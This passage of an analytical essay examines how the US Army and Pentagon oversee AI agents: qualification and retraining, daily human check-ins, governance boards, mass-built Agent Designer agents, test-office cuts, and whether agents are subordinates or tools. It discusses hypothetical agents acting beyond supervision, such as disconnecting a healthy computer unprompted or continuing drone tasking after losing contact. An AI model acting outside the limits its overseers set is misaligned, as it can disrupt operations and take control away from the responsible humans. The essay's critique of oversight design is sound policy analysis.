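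Each agent has a work role that humans also hold, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs* reports that an agent must qualify for its job before it receives missions, and that staff correct and retrain it after an error. Agents practise in a sandbox, an isolated test network, before they work on the Army's part of the real network. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that no agent had strayed so far.

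Ceder reported for Military Times that personnel watch the agents do routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether an agent may go on doing a particular task unsupervised. For now, Eubank says, all the work has a human in the loop, and every team of agents checks in with its human team daily. He says the task force asks about each task, "Do we let it do that on its own?" (MeriTalk, 2026).

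Deciding task by task is sound because it resembles granting one permission at a time. The public accounts leave out the board's criteria, its members and whether its approvals expire. It is also unclear what happens to a qualification after retraining. Unlike sending a person on a course, retraining a model can change how it handles tasks it used to do well, so an agent should have to qualify again.

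Eubank also said that in two days an agent could complete work that took an analytics support officer six months. He commands the programme and did not describe the task or how anyone judged the quality, so the figure is only a claim. If people spent 13 days checking the result, the job would take 15 days instead of about 130 working days, which is still nearly nine times faster.

But if an agent does six months of an analyst's work in two days, as claimed, each daily check-in covers about three months of work, which is longer than most supervisors would leave a new analyst alone. A daily review also comes too late to keep a human in the loop for anything the agent has done since the last one. This may be acceptable while agents only read. Before they do more than that, the command would need a review after a set amount of work rather than once a day.

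Under Project Griffin, the Army wants agents to respond to intruders within limits that a human operator sets, and it planned to award two contracts on 16 October. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, says its existing detection software has a success rate of roughly 90%. A false alarm wastes an hour when people respond, but an agent that responds by itself could disconnect a healthy computer in the middle of an operation.

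### Half a million agents and a smaller test office

Eubank has about ten people for a limited set of agents, but the rest of the department has a much larger problem. In early 2026 the Pentagon gave its three million personnel Agent Designer, a Google tool on the GenAI.mil portal that builds agents from plain-English descriptions. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* says the agents can perform tasks in several steps, take in various data sources and "be shared with teams for immediate deployment". This process has no obvious point at which anyone would classify them.

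By mid-April personnel had built more than 103,000 agents in less than five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026). In June the Department of War (2026) counted "hundreds of thousands". The largest figure, more than half a million, comes from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated page that Google sponsored. Congress heard a lower figure in May than the one reported in April, more than 60,000, so the counts may not measure the same thing.

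Officials answer that the agents are authorised for unclassified work only and operate within clear boundaries. But the authorisation concerns information security and doesn't establish whether an agent's draft is right. One of the most popular kinds of agent is used to draft staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. A wrong estimate can mislead a commander even if every fact in it is unclassified.

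The intelligence security official who expects governing all the agents to be nearly impossible also told Defense One that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge. Reviewing half a million agents for 15 minutes each would take 125,000 hours, or about 60 people working for a year. Repeating the review every 90 days would take about 250 people. A department of three million could spare that many, but 15 minutes is only long enough to read an agent's list of permissions, and far too short for 300 test runs.

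Most of the agents probably don't need more than that. In April, personnel used them about 180,000 times a week, which is fewer than two uses per agent. An automatic inventory could identify the agents that can change something outside themselves and those that many people use for operational work. Only these would need an owner and an expiry date, and the rest could lapse after a few months without use.

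The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which might have tested the serious cases, has shrunk. It oversees realistic testing of major weapons, and Senator Kelly's bill would also have it review AI capabilities. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and functions that the law did not require, and expected to save $300 million a year. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists authorised civilian posts that total 89 in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

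Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The cuts affected cyber assessment less than other areas in the end, with nine of its ten posts back by January. Even at full strength, the office would probably never have examined a headquarters tool like B, because it is not a major weapon programme. The cuts matter more because they leave fewer experts to advise a unit that has to run its own tests. The division that teaches responsible AI is unlikely to fill its vacancies either, according to the audit that KJZZ reported.

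### Subordinates or tools

Army Cyber Command gives its agents work roles and qualifications, and Eubank says it treats each one like a new human operator. Nichols (2026), a major and cyber officer in the US Air Force, argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* for making that the general rule. He says that agents able to act on a commander's intent should be commanded as forces rather than used as tools. He would place them in units under a human commander. A certifying officer would revalidate any model the unit retrains, and a lawyer would set limits before missions. Each unit would keep the model versions, the orders and a record of every human intervention. He would not yet extend this to physical force.

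Nichols's argument about responsibility is stronger than his choice of words. When a commander delegates to a captain, the captain becomes answerable too, and the army can retrain, relieve or punish a captain who fails. An agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. It can also pass tasks to other agents in words that no person wrote. Nichols concludes that the share of responsibility a captain would have carried falls on the commander who fielded the agents, and he wants command arrangements that ensure "no human can hide behind what their agents did".

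Those who regard an agent as a sophisticated tool can reach the same conclusion more directly, because people don't assign a rifle a share of the blame. President Trump's June memorandum also fits the tool view better, because it defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals. Nichols reads the memorandum's call for systems that "respect the chain of command" as a sign that agents are subordinates, because only something able to break a rule can respect it. But the phrase could equally be an instruction to designers about permissions.

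The practical disagreement is over what should happen when nobody can supervise the system. Nichols expects a good subordinate to carry on within the commander's intent after losing contact. On that view, if the river headquarters lost its link to B, B would keep sending drones to look for bridging vehicles. If B is a tool, its permission to move drones should end when the link is lost, and the drones should return to their operators' last orders.

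The second rule is safer for B because a commander's trust in a subordinate depends on that person staying much the same from month to month, and an update can change B overnight. Copies of a model also share their faults, so a flaw in B's model would appear in every headquarters that runs it, as Nichols himself points out, whereas a tired analyst's mistakes are limited to one person. The records and named commander he proposes are worth adopting under either view. A commander who prefers to call B a subordinate should still make its qualification expire.
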